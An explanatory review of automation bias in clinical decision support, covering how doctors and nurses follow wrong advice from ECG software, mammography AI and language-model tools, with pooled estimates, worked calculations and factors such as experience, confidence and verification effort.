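# Automation bias in clinical decision support: when clinicians over-trust computer advice

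## What automation bias is and how the 2012 review measured it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation, where pilots work alongside automated monitors, and later applied the idea to medicine as software began to advise doctors and nurses. This software, called a clinical decision support system, gives advice about a particular patient, such as a diagnosis, a warning or a drug choice. Clinicians mostly perform better with it, but its advice is sometimes wrong, and a clinician who has stopped checking will repeat its mistakes.

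Many electrocardiogram (ECG) machines print their own reading next to the tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Suppose the machine prints "atrial fibrillation", an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, but the patient's rhythm is normal. A doctor who accepts the reading and prescribes a blood thinner makes a commission error, which means doing something wrong because the computer advised it. Now suppose the patient is having a heart attack and the printed reading doesn't mention it. A doctor who misses the heart attack for that reason makes an omission error, which means missing something because the computer did not point it out.

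Both cases are realistic. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* reports that software in one Swedish region falsely diagnosed 89 of 988 primary care patients with one of these two rhythm disorders. Physicians left 36 of the 89 diagnoses uncorrected, and 12 patients received blood thinners they did not need. Software can create even more opportunities for omission errors. *Human–Computer Agreement of Electrocardiogram Interpretation* compared readings of 200 ECGs recorded before patients reached hospital. The software raised no false alarms but missed 42 of 100 heart attacks of a type that needs urgent treatment.

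Automation complacency, a related idea, means monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works. A doctor who barely glances at the tracing after seeing several hundred correct printouts is complacent in this sense. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists the conditions under which people are least likely to catch a machine's errors: a generally reliable system, several tasks at once and the end of a shift. Complacency mostly concerns how people divide their attention when they have too much to attend to, whereas automation bias can also affect someone with a single case and plenty of time. In their definition of automation bias, Mosier and colleagues described automated cues serving as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (reproduced in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software). The two overlap in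 practice, since either can lead to an omission or a commission error, and many experiments cannot distinguish them.

### Why people defer

Accepting a computer's advice saves the effort of checking. Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995) found in *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions* that doctors who had the computer's reading spent 15 seconds less on each ECG, a cut of 25%. Lee and Moray, who studied operators of automated equipment in the 1990s, thought of reliance as a trade-off between trust in the system and confidence in oneself. On this view, a doctor who is unsure about ECGs will rely on the printout more than one who reads them daily. People may also hand over some of the responsibility along with the task, a suggestion that PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* traces to work from 1996.

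Deferring to an aid is often sensible, especially when people have no other information. In a 2002 experiment, Wiegmann had 50 students diagnose a pump using only aids that were right 80% of the time. Students who almost always agreed with the aids were right on 78% of trials, close to the best anyone could do. Those who tried to guess when the aids were wrong did worse. A doctor with an ECG can also read the tracing, and the same habit of deferring then becomes a bias.

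### What the review collected

By 2009 medicine had plenty of anecdotes about over-reliance but few measurements. In 2012 Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published *Automation bias: a systematic review of frequency, effect mediators, and mitigators*, on how often automation bias occurs, what makes it more or less likely, and what reduces it. Between September 2009 and January 2010 they searched five databases covering medicine, nursing, psychology, engineering and general science for English-language papers of any date. They kept 74 of the 13,821 papers they found. Each study had to have people using an automated aid and record something about how they used it. They excluded trials that reported only patient outcomes and studies that only compared the performance of software with that of doctors.

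About 30 of the 74 studies came from healthcare, and nearly half of those were on computer-aided detection, which is software that marks suspicious spots on medical images. Another 26 came from aviation, and the rest came from military work, general research on human-computer interaction and other areas.

In a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, 80 students performed a simulated flight task, some with a monitoring aid that was right 94% of the time. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who watched the gauges without an aid. When the aid gave a false instruction, the students using it followed the instruction about two-thirds of the time.

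The medical evidence was patchier. Zheng and colleagues (2001) had seven radiologists read mammograms with computer marks of varying quality. When the marks covered only half of the abnormalities, the radiologists missed more of the unmarked ones. They had found about 30% of the ones they missed when reading without the computer, so these were fairly clear omission errors. Other imaging studies found no such effect. In the field trial of ACORN, a system that advised emergency doctors on chest pain, doctors with the system made the right decision in 77% of cases and doctors without it in 84%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Few of the healthcare studies had set out to measure automation bias, which appeared in data collected to answer other questions.

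### The pooled estimate

The reviewers combined the results of four experiments that compared clinicians' errors with and without a computer's advice, in cases where the advice was wrong. They used a risk ratio, which is the rate of an outcome in one group divided by the rate in the comparison group. The ratio was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), meaning that clinicians who had the wrong advice were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than those who did not.

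Three of the four experiments used ECGs. Hillson and colleagues gave forty family doctors and general internists ten short case descriptions, each with an ECG, and randomly assigned half of the doctors to also receive the computer's report. Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti had thirty internal medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) read ECGs with or without the computer's interpretation, which was wrong on 12 of 54 findings (*Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, 2003). In Southern's trial (*The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, 2009), 105 residents at teaching conferences each drew a handout from a concealed stack. All the handouts had the same ECG, but some included a computer reading that wrongly reported acute ischemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle.

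In the fourth experiment, which was on a different topic, Sowan and colleagues (2006) had nurses in children's intensive care check whether infusion pumps matched the doctor's order, using computer-generated orders for some pumps and handwritten orders for others.

| Experiment | Errors with computer input | Errors without | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson and colleagues | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.51) | 43.4% |
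| Tsai and colleagues | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 (0.96 to 1.48) | 34.0% |
| Sowan and colleagues | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 (0.92 to 1.87) | 12.8% |
| Southern's trial | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 (1.05 to 2.37) | 9.8% |
| All four | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) | 100% |

In the bottom row, clinicians erred in 54% of decisions when they received wrong advice and in 42% without it. So of every 100 decisions made with wrong advice, about 12 were wrong because of the advice and about 42 would have been wrong anyway. A researcher who looked only at the 54% and concluded that clinicians follow wrong advice more than half the time would overstate the advice's influence more than fourfold.

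The high baseline is not so surprising, because ECGs are hard to read. *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* cites a pooled analysis in which even cardiologists had a median accuracy of 74.9%. Tracings that the software misreads are probably also harder than average for people. The baseline is high with newer tools too. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians gave the AI's wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations when they could see it, and in 19 of 47 when it was hidden. The Swedish records have no such comparison group, so nobody can tell how many of those 36 uncorrected readings the physicians would have got wrong without the software.

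Subtracting the baseline hides part of the effect, though. Tsai and colleagues also reported that 67.7% of the residents' errors matched the computer's when they saw its wrong reading, compared with 34.6% when they didn't. Those percentages fit 63 of the 93 errors in the first column of the table and 27 of the 78 in the second. Errors that matched the computer's thus more than doubled, from 27 to 63, while other errors fell from 51 to 30. A resident who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the computer's has deferred to the machine but adds nothing to the error total. The 1.26 is therefore a fair measure of extra mistakes, but it probably understates how much advice sways people.

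### How well the estimate holds up

The three ECG experiments account for 87% of the weight. Sowan's experiment fits poorly with them because its nurses were checking a pump's settings against a computer-generated order, and the mistakes were in the settings. A nurse who overlooked one had failed to spot an error rather than followed bad advice. Leaving this experiment out hardly changes the result, since the other three, combined with the same weights, again give about 1.26, with an interval of roughly 1.09 to 1.44. But the estimate then applies only to doctors reading ECGs in exercises, and it rests on few wrong computer readings, apparently three in Hillson's experiment, twelve in Tsai's and one in Southern's. The estimate could have been different if those errors had been more plausible or less so.

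The review appears to have counted each resident in Southern's trial twice, once for reading the ECG and once for recommending treatment, because it lists 210 decisions from 105 residents. The trial's abstract reports no significant effect on how residents read the ECG, but 30% of those with the false reading recommended revascularization, a procedure to reopen blocked heart arteries, against 10% of those without it. The abstract's percentages are consistent with 28 of 56 residents reading ischemia with the false report and 20 of 49 without it. Adding the 17 and 5 who recommended revascularization gives exactly the 45 and 25 in the review's table. The resulting 1.57 combines a small, uncertain effect on interpretation with a threefold effect on treatment recommendations.

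The false report seems to have pushed residents towards an invasive procedure even when it did not change what they said they saw on the tracing. Among residents who read ischemia, 54% of those with the report wanted revascularization, against 25% of those without it. Perhaps the report served as a second opinion and made them more confident. A study that recorded only diagnoses would miss this effect. The result comes from one ECG, so it needs repeating.

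The pooling method treats every decision as if it came from a different person, which was not true in any of the ECG experiments. Double counting is the extreme case of this problem. Hillson's 120 decisions came from 40 doctors, which is consistent with each doctor seeing three wrong reports. Answers from the same doctor tend to be similar, so three of them carry less information than answers from three different doctors, and the true interval is wider than the printed one. For example, if answers from the same doctor had a modest correlation of 0.2, Hillson's interval would widen from 1.02–1.51 to about 0.99–1.56 and would no longer exclude no effect.

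Tsai's study is less clear. Its 360 decisions are consistent with thirty residents making twelve each, and the residents probably saw some ECGs with the computer's reading and some without. Comparing people with themselves can make an estimate more precise, and the pooled analysis did not account for that either.

The direction of the effect still looks reliable. All four experiments lean the same way, and in a later one, *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), a single wrong suggestion substantially reduced the accuracy of ECG readings. The size of the effect is much less certain than "1.11 to 1.44" suggests. Suggestions raised accuracy overall in the 2017 experiment, and *Impact of computer interpreted ECGs* reports that computer readings improved physicians' accuracy by 13.2%, so the effect doesn't imply that doctors should work without them. The pooled estimate covers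 only the cases where the computer is wrong, and the practical harm depends on how common those are.

### Watching people change their minds

A different design measures the behaviour more directly. The clinician answers, sees the advice and answers again. A change from a correct answer to an incorrect one is called a negative consultation, and a change from incorrect to correct is a positive consultation. Answers that were wrong before the advice don't count as negative consultations, so this design avoids the 42% problem. Goddard and her co-authors considered this the clearest measure of automation bias and found four studies that reported it.

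The term "negative consultation" comes from *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999), which tested two diagnostic systems on difficult cases. Negative consultations made up 6% of cases and positive ones 12%, so the systems helped twice as often as they hurt. In *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses*, by Berner, Maisiak and colleagues, 70 residents used Quick Medical Reference, a diagnostic program, on four hard cases each. In 21 of 272 cases, or 8%, a resident who had the right diagnosis beforehand lost it afterwards. Residents counted as having the right diagnosis if it appeared anywhere on a list of up to 20, so a negative consultation meant dropping it from the list altogether.

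The other two studies let clinicians look things up. Westbrook and colleagues gave 75 clinicians eight questions and an online information retrieval system. Correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, while 7% of answers went from right to wrong. McKibbon and colleagues found the highest rate of right-to-wrong changes, 11%, and almost no net improvement. *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* reports that their physicians had 18 of 46 answers correct before searching and 19 after. At an 11% rate, about five answers went from right to wrong, so about six went from wrong to right, which the before-and-after totals don't show.

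These rates also have weaknesses. None of the four studies had a group that reconsidered its answers without advice, and some people change a right answer just because they are asked to reconsider. Berner and colleagues pointed out that a negative consultation could mean either that the system gave misleading information or that the user misread good information. By a strict definition, Westbrook and McKibbon did not test decision support, because a search engine returns documents, not advice about a particular patient.

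The largest difficulty is that all four rates are shares of all cases, including those in which the clinician did not start with a right answer. In McKibbon's study, physicians changed five right answers to wrong ones, which is 11% of all 46 questions but 28% of the 18 they first answered correctly. The rate also depends on how often the computer errs. For example, if a doctor is first right in 70 of 100 cases, the computer is wrong in 10 of those 70, and the doctor accepts the wrong advice in 5, the rate of negative consultations is 5%. If the computer is instead wrong in 20 of those 70 and the doctor still accepts half of the wrong advice, the rate is 10%.

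Two further measures deal with this. Resistance to wrong advice is the share of cases in which the clinician kept the right answer, out of those where the clinician was first right and the computer wrong. In the imaginary example it is 50% both times. Adoption of correct advice is the share of cases in which the clinician switched to the right answer, out of those where the clinician was first wrong and the computer right. Researchers need both measures because a doctor who ignores the computer entirely scores 100% on resistance and 0% on adoption. To calculate them, researchers must record the first answer, the advice and the final answer for every case. Very few of the healthcare studies in the 2012 review even reported how often their system was wrong.

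## How clinicians respond when an AI tool is wrong

Researchers who study newer AI tools usually plant the errors themselves, because a good tool makes too few mistakes to study in a small experiment. In the best-known example, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

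Radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, 25% among moderately experienced ones and 46% among very experienced ones.

These drops probably overstate the harm, because nobody in the experiment read mammograms without suggestions, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging also reported. For example, if the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points and the right ones raised it by 20.

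In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten experienced British screening readers assess 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a real commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers made more omission errors when they used it, and their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%.

The results for false alarms are harder to explain. When the tool marked a harmless spot on a healthy woman's scan, the readers correctly cleared 39% of these women, up from 21% without the tool. Simply following the tool would have led them to recall more of these women, not fewer. The unaided round always came first, so perhaps the readers had become less inclined to recall anyone by the second round, which would also lower sensitivity. Eye-tracking showed that they fixated slightly less often on the cancers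 the tool had missed (0.44 fixations per second, down from 0.47), which gives some support to the idea that the tool made them look less carefully.

### Wrong advice from a chatbot

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the chatbot's unmodified, error-free recommendations. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

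Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since the advice contained errors in only half of the second group's cases, the gap on those cases was presumably about twice as large.

No group worked unaided in this trial either, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the raw gap on the other three would be about 23 points, or roughly 85% against 62%. If physicians working alone would have scored 75% on those three cases, the errors lowered scores by 13 points, and the other 10 points are the benefit of good advice that the flawed group never received. The trial shows that the quality of the advice matters a great deal,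 but not whether physicians with a chatbot that errs half the time do worse than physicians without one.

### When advice changes the treatment

In Southern's ECG trial, a false computer reading affected residents' management plans more than their interpretation of the ECG. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a similar effect on management in breast imaging. Twenty radiology residents read text reports of 15 invented cases, without images. Each report included an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was deliberately wrong in half of the 300 readings. The residents chose the right management, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 84% of readings with a right estimate and 67% with a wrong one. Nearly all of the difference came from residents early in their training, whose rate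 of correct choices fell from 77% to 45%.

In 93 of the readings with a wrong AI estimate, the resident still gave the case the right BI-RADS score. But in 19% of those 93, the resident chose management that fitted the AI's estimate rather than the score. It is not known whether the estimate changed any resident's plan, because the residents answered only once, with the estimate in view. Ordering an extra scan when a tool reports a high risk may also be ordinary caution.

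The residents had some doubts about the wrong estimates, with a median confidence of 2 out of 5, compared with 4 for the right ones. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, found the same mismatch among 59 nurses and nine physicians, who trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted 374 of the 748 wrong ones. Some may not have known the answer, which the study can't rule out because it did not ask for their own diagnosis first.

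In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians direct evidence that an AI system was wrong. The physicians decided whether to give a drug to each of 60 fictitious patients and learned after every decision whether the patient had recovered. The system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the label made no difference.

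| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 70 | 68 |
| Judged effectiveness for "less sensitive" patients (0–100) | 51 | 47 |
| Correct judgment for both | 50 | 0 |

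Part of the explanation may be that following a label can create evidence for it. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, only because more of them got the drug. To recognize this, a physician has to compare treated and untreated patients with the same label, but a physician who treats 89% of a group of 30 leaves only about three untreated.

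In the second experiment, only the gap of about 20 points between the two groups of patients is due to the AI. The experiment doesn't show that the AI made physicians believe in a useless drug, because people often credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway, and there was no comparison group that worked without labels. The disease was also imaginary, so the physicians had no medical knowledge to check the label against, and deferring to it was more reasonable than it would be with a familiar illness.

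### A worked example

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate. Performance improved overall, but in 38 of 560 assessments (7%) an expert replaced a right answer with a wrong one after wrong advice. This rate is within the 6% to 11% range of the older studies of negative consultations, which also reported a share of all cases. Some of the 38 changes may be ordinary variation, because few people would give exactly the same estimate twice.

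*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) reports enough data to calculate both resistance and adoption. The researchers built CORA, a language model that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook before answering and displays the passages it used. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw CORA's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and could then change their own. The researchers planted no errors, so all the wrong advice came from CORA's own mistakes.

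Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published totals allow a full breakdown of the 736 decisions:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| All | | 736 | 608 |

When physicians were initially wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its advice in 110 of 171 cases (64%). When they were initially right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%) and gave it up in the other 17 (35%). The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, but the remaining cases suggest that reconsideration alone explains little of this switching. When CORA agreed with a right answer, physicians abandoned it in only 6 of 473 cases, and when both were wrong, no physician found the right answer on a second try.

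Whether such a tool helps depends on how often each kind of disagreement occurs. On average, physicians gained 0.64 right answers each time they were wrong and CORA was right, and lost 0.35 each time they were right and CORA was wrong. Gains and losses cancel out when

0.643 × (cases with a wrong physician and right advice) = 0.354 × (cases with a right physician and wrong advice).

CORA would do no net good if physicians who were right received wrong advice about 1.8 times (0.643 / 0.354) as often as physicians who were wrong received right advice. In the study the ratio was 48 to 171, or 0.28, so the benefit was large. If the two numbers had been reversed, physicians would have gained about 31 right answers and lost about 61.

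The break-even ratio of 1.8 is rough because it rests on only 48 cases of wrong advice. The 95% interval for resistance runs from 51% to 78%, and that uncertainty alone would put the ratio between 1.3 and 3.0. The calculation also counts every error equally. If abandoning a right diagnosis did twice as much harm as failing to correct a wrong one, the ratio would halve to 0.9.

The same rates give a rough idea of how accurate a tool has to be to help more often than it harms. If *p* is the share of cases the physician gets right alone, *q* is the share the tool gets right, and their errors are unrelated, the gain per case is 0.643 × (1 − *p*) × *q* and the loss is 0.354 × *p* × (1 − *q*). A physician who is right 71% of the time, as in this study, breaks even with a tool that is right only 57% of the time. For a physician who is right 90% of the time, the tool must reach 83%, and for one who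 is right 95% of the time, 91%. In practice, physicians would probably lose trust in a tool that was wrong 43% of the time, so the 57% figure shouldn't be taken too literally.

### The effect of citations

Physicians were much more likely to resist CORA's wrong advice when none of its sources seemed to support it. They kept their right answer in 23 of 25 such cases (92%), but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when at least one source seemed to support CORA's answer. They also adopted correct advice more often when it had apparent support (77%) than when it did not (34%). The break-even ratio was therefore 4.25 without apparent support and only about 1.2 with it.

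Paying attention to the sources was still reasonable, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw support and on 66% of the rest. When physicians saw support, they gained 93 right answers and lost 15, so most of CORA's benefit also came from these cases. But a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and physicians did not reliably notice when this happened.

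Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random, so their results do not establish that adding a citation cuts resistance from 92% to 35%. The physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already half believed that answer may have rated the sources generously.

### Evidence of benefit, and of too little reliance

The strongest evidence for AI assistance comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists as usual. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarizes its results. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which can be ones that screening missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76).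 These gains may not carry over everywhere. AuntMinnie reported that a US practice where one radiologist reads each scan saw no significant change in cancer detection after it introduced an AI tool.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists diagnose 658 lung cases with and without an AI system called PulmoFoundation, with a four-week break between the two rounds. Accuracy was 91.7% with the system and 83.2% without it. Across 5,264 pairs of readings, 477 diagnoses were wrong without AI and right with it. Another 32 were right without AI and wrong with it, and in only 12 of those did the pathologist adopt a wrong AI diagnosis.

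Still, the pathologists missed most of the system's mistakes. It was wrong in only 120 readings, and in 93 of those the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong one. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right alone. Pathologists who had been right alone saw wrong advice in at most 39 readings (120 minus 81), so they changed to the wrong diagnosis in at least 31% of these, close to the 35% in the CORA study.

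The pathologists made far more errors by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. By my count from the published totals, they made roughly 350 of their final errors with the correct diagnosis on the screen.

Some clinicians hardly use the advice at all. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant before and after seeing AI advice. The dermatologists switched from a wrong answer to follow correct advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%), and kept a right answer against wrong advice in 487 of 569 (86%). Their resistance to wrong advice mostly reflects a reluctance to change any answer, as they gave up right answers slightly more often (14%) than wrong ones. They gained 139 right answers and lost 82, and accuracy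 rose by about one percentage point.

Doctors using chatbots have shown the same reluctance. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use GPT-4 with physicians who had only conventional resources. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The model is now old, but the result shows that physicians can gain almost nothing from a tool more accurate than they are.

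Low reliance also occurs in real screening. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that in a Swedish study of about 55,000 women, radiologists recalled 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone and 14.2% of those flagged by one radiologist alone. But 22% of the recalled women in the AI-only group had cancer, compared with 3.4% in the other group. The radiologists probably recalled the most suspicious of the AI's cases, so the cancer rate among those they did not recall would have been lower.

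### How both can be true

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane discusses Taib's study alongside another from July 2026, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of specialists. He argues that the human reader explains why their results differ. I think the mix of cases explains at least as much. Suppose a tool misses 10 of every 100 cancers. If readers' sensitivity on those 10 falls from 71% to 39%, as in Taib's study, they miss about three more cancers. They still find more cancers overall if the tool helps them find four more of the other 90.

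The experiments contain far more wrong advice than the trials that found a benefit. The advice was wrong in 30% of Dratsch's main set, 47% of Taib's and half of the flawed group's cases in Qazi's trial. CORA was wrong in 12.5% of decisions and PulmoFoundation in 2.3%. If CORA had been wrong in a random half of decisions and physicians had responded the same way, they would have lost about 92 right answers and gained only 69. The same behavior can therefore produce a net loss in one study and a large benefit in another.

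Planted errors can also fall on easy cases, where clinicians have more correct answers that wrong advice could change, while a tool's own errors tend to fall on hard cases. In the CORA study, physicians working without the tool were right in 71% of all decisions, but in only 52% of those where CORA was wrong. Pathologists working without PulmoFoundation were right in about 83% of readings, but in at most a third of those that the tool got wrong.

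Experiments may understate the problem in another way. Clinicians who see a tool fail every third time have good reason to check it, but a tool that is nearly always right encourages complacency. They may therefore accept a larger share of wrong advice when it is rare, even though the total harm is smaller. None of these studies tested this by varying the error rate.

Errors are not always rare in practice, either. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning model, already used in hospitals, that scored 0.63 in an independent test on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even PulmoFoundation did much worse on a task outside the pathologists' trial. It wrongly predicted spread to the lymph nodes in 95 of 300 patients whose cancer had not spread there.

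## What makes clinicians more or less likely to follow wrong advice

The 2012 reviewers also collected evidence on what makes automation bias more or less likely. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), sets out this evidence factor by factor. Most factors had been tested in only a few experiments, often with pilots or students instead of clinicians. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covers 45 studies of AI advice, each with at least 30 participants. Only two took place in real clinical settings.

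When a tool is accurate, a remedy that makes clinicians distrust all its advice can easily do more harm than good. A better remedy would help them tell wrong advice from right, but few studies have measured both how often clinicians reject wrong advice and how often they accept right advice.

### Experience, confidence and trust

Eight papers in the 2012 review dealt with experience. People new to a task generally followed wrong advice more often, though they also tended to benefit most from advice. Experience with the system itself could have the opposite effect. In one monitoring experiment, people watched a system less closely as they became used to it.

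Newer studies give mixed evidence that experience protects clinicians against wrong advice. In Dratsch's mammography experiment, experience weakened the effect of wrong suggestions but did not remove it. Jackson and colleagues found five studies in which experts accepted AI advice less often than non-experts and five with no clear relationship between expertise and acceptance. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice specifically. But experts who accept less advice, whether right or wrong, will follow less wrong advice even if they are no better at recognizing it.

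Confidence has a more consistent effect. In Dreiseitl's 2005 study of skin lesions, physicians were more likely to accept a computer's advice when they were less sure of their own diagnosis, and two of the newer AI studies found the same. Deferring when unsure makes sense if unsure physicians are wrong more often, but it can lead a physician to drop a correct diagnosis they were unsure of, or to keep a wrong one they were confident in.

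Goddard thought trust in the system was possibly the strongest influence. Clinicians' prior attitudes to AI were also among the most consistent predictors of acceptance in the 2026 review. Trust seems to change how much advice clinicians accept, but none of the studies in the review tested whether prior attitudes affected performance.

### Why checking fails

A clinician usually has to check wrong advice against other evidence to have a good reason to reject it. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian medical students near the end of their degrees to prescribe drugs for nine invented patients each in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. One drug on each patient's list was dangerous for that patient, and the students could open a drug reference with all the information they needed to identify that drug.

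The prescribing system gave no alerts for three patients and correctly warned about the dangerous drug for another three. For the other three, it did not warn about the dangerous drug and warned about a safe one instead.

| | Prescribed the dangerous drug (omission error) | Left out a safe drug (commission error) |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 159 of 324 (49%) | 24 of 324 (7%) |
| Correct alerts | 28 of 338 (8%) | 18 of 338 (5%) |
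| Wrong alerts | 277 of 356 (78%) | 229 of 356 (64%) |

Wrong alerts multiplied omission errors by about 1.6 and commission errors by almost nine. But both kinds of wrong advice came in the same scenario, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. A student who saw the false warning may have assumed it was the only problem on the list and stopped looking, which would have added to the omission errors.

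The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check them. This general warning clearly wasn't enough. It may have helped a little, but every group received it, so its effect can't be measured.

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) later analyzed how students in the same experiment used the reference. Among students who used it, those without alerts spent 34% of their time reading it. This fell to 27% with wrong alerts and 18% with correct ones. Students were also less likely to look up the dangerous drug when the system failed to warn about it than when they had no alert system.

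Students who didn't open the page that would have exposed the dangerous drug made more errors, but many who opened it still missed the drug. This happened 46% of the time with wrong alerts and 35% of the time with no alerts. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". The students chose whether to check, so part of the link between checking and accuracy may be due to careful students checking more often.

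Making the task more complex did not increase the bias. With wrong alerts, students missed the dangerous drug 75% of the time when patients needed eight drugs and 79% when they needed three. Without alerts, they missed it 48% and 46% of the time, so the eight-drug cases were probably not hard enough to make a difference. Interruptions made no clear difference either, perhaps because the half-finished order was still on the screen when students returned to it.

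Students spent a smaller share of their time on the reference when the list was long (20% against 34%), but long lists took about twice as long to complete (a median of 5 minutes 25 seconds against 2 minutes 45 seconds). By a rough calculation, students read the reference for about a minute in either case, even though the long lists had more drugs to check.

These results seem to conflict with *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), a review in which Lyell and Coiera link automation bias to cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands. They found the bias even in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis in which the advice was hard to verify, and suggested reducing cognitive load as a remedy. But in the prescribing experiment, students who made omission errors had experienced lower cognitive load than those who did not.

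Both findings may arise because people stop checking when checking is hard, and then have less to think about. If so, making the work easier in general might achieve little, but making each check quicker could help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment outside medicine, with 2,784 participants, that fits this idea. The participants were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. They were also less likely to correct them when they had a more favorable view of AI.

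Making advice quicker to check should mainly reduce acceptance of wrong advice, because checking correct advice usually confirms it. The Lyell studies did not test this directly, and the benefit would be smaller if clinicians looked at the relevant information without taking it in.

### Workload and time pressure

The evidence on workload in Goddard's 2012 review was mixed. Several studies suggested that people rely more on automation when they have more to do, but in one experiment harder trials led people to inspect the data more closely. For time pressure, the review relied mainly on a 2001 experiment by Sarter, which suggested that hurried users tend to favour the computer's advice.

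Later tests have not settled how time pressure affects automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent among pathologists but did make it more severe. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a related pathology experiment in which AI advice reinforced an expert's wrong estimate when the two agreed, but time pressure weakened that effect.

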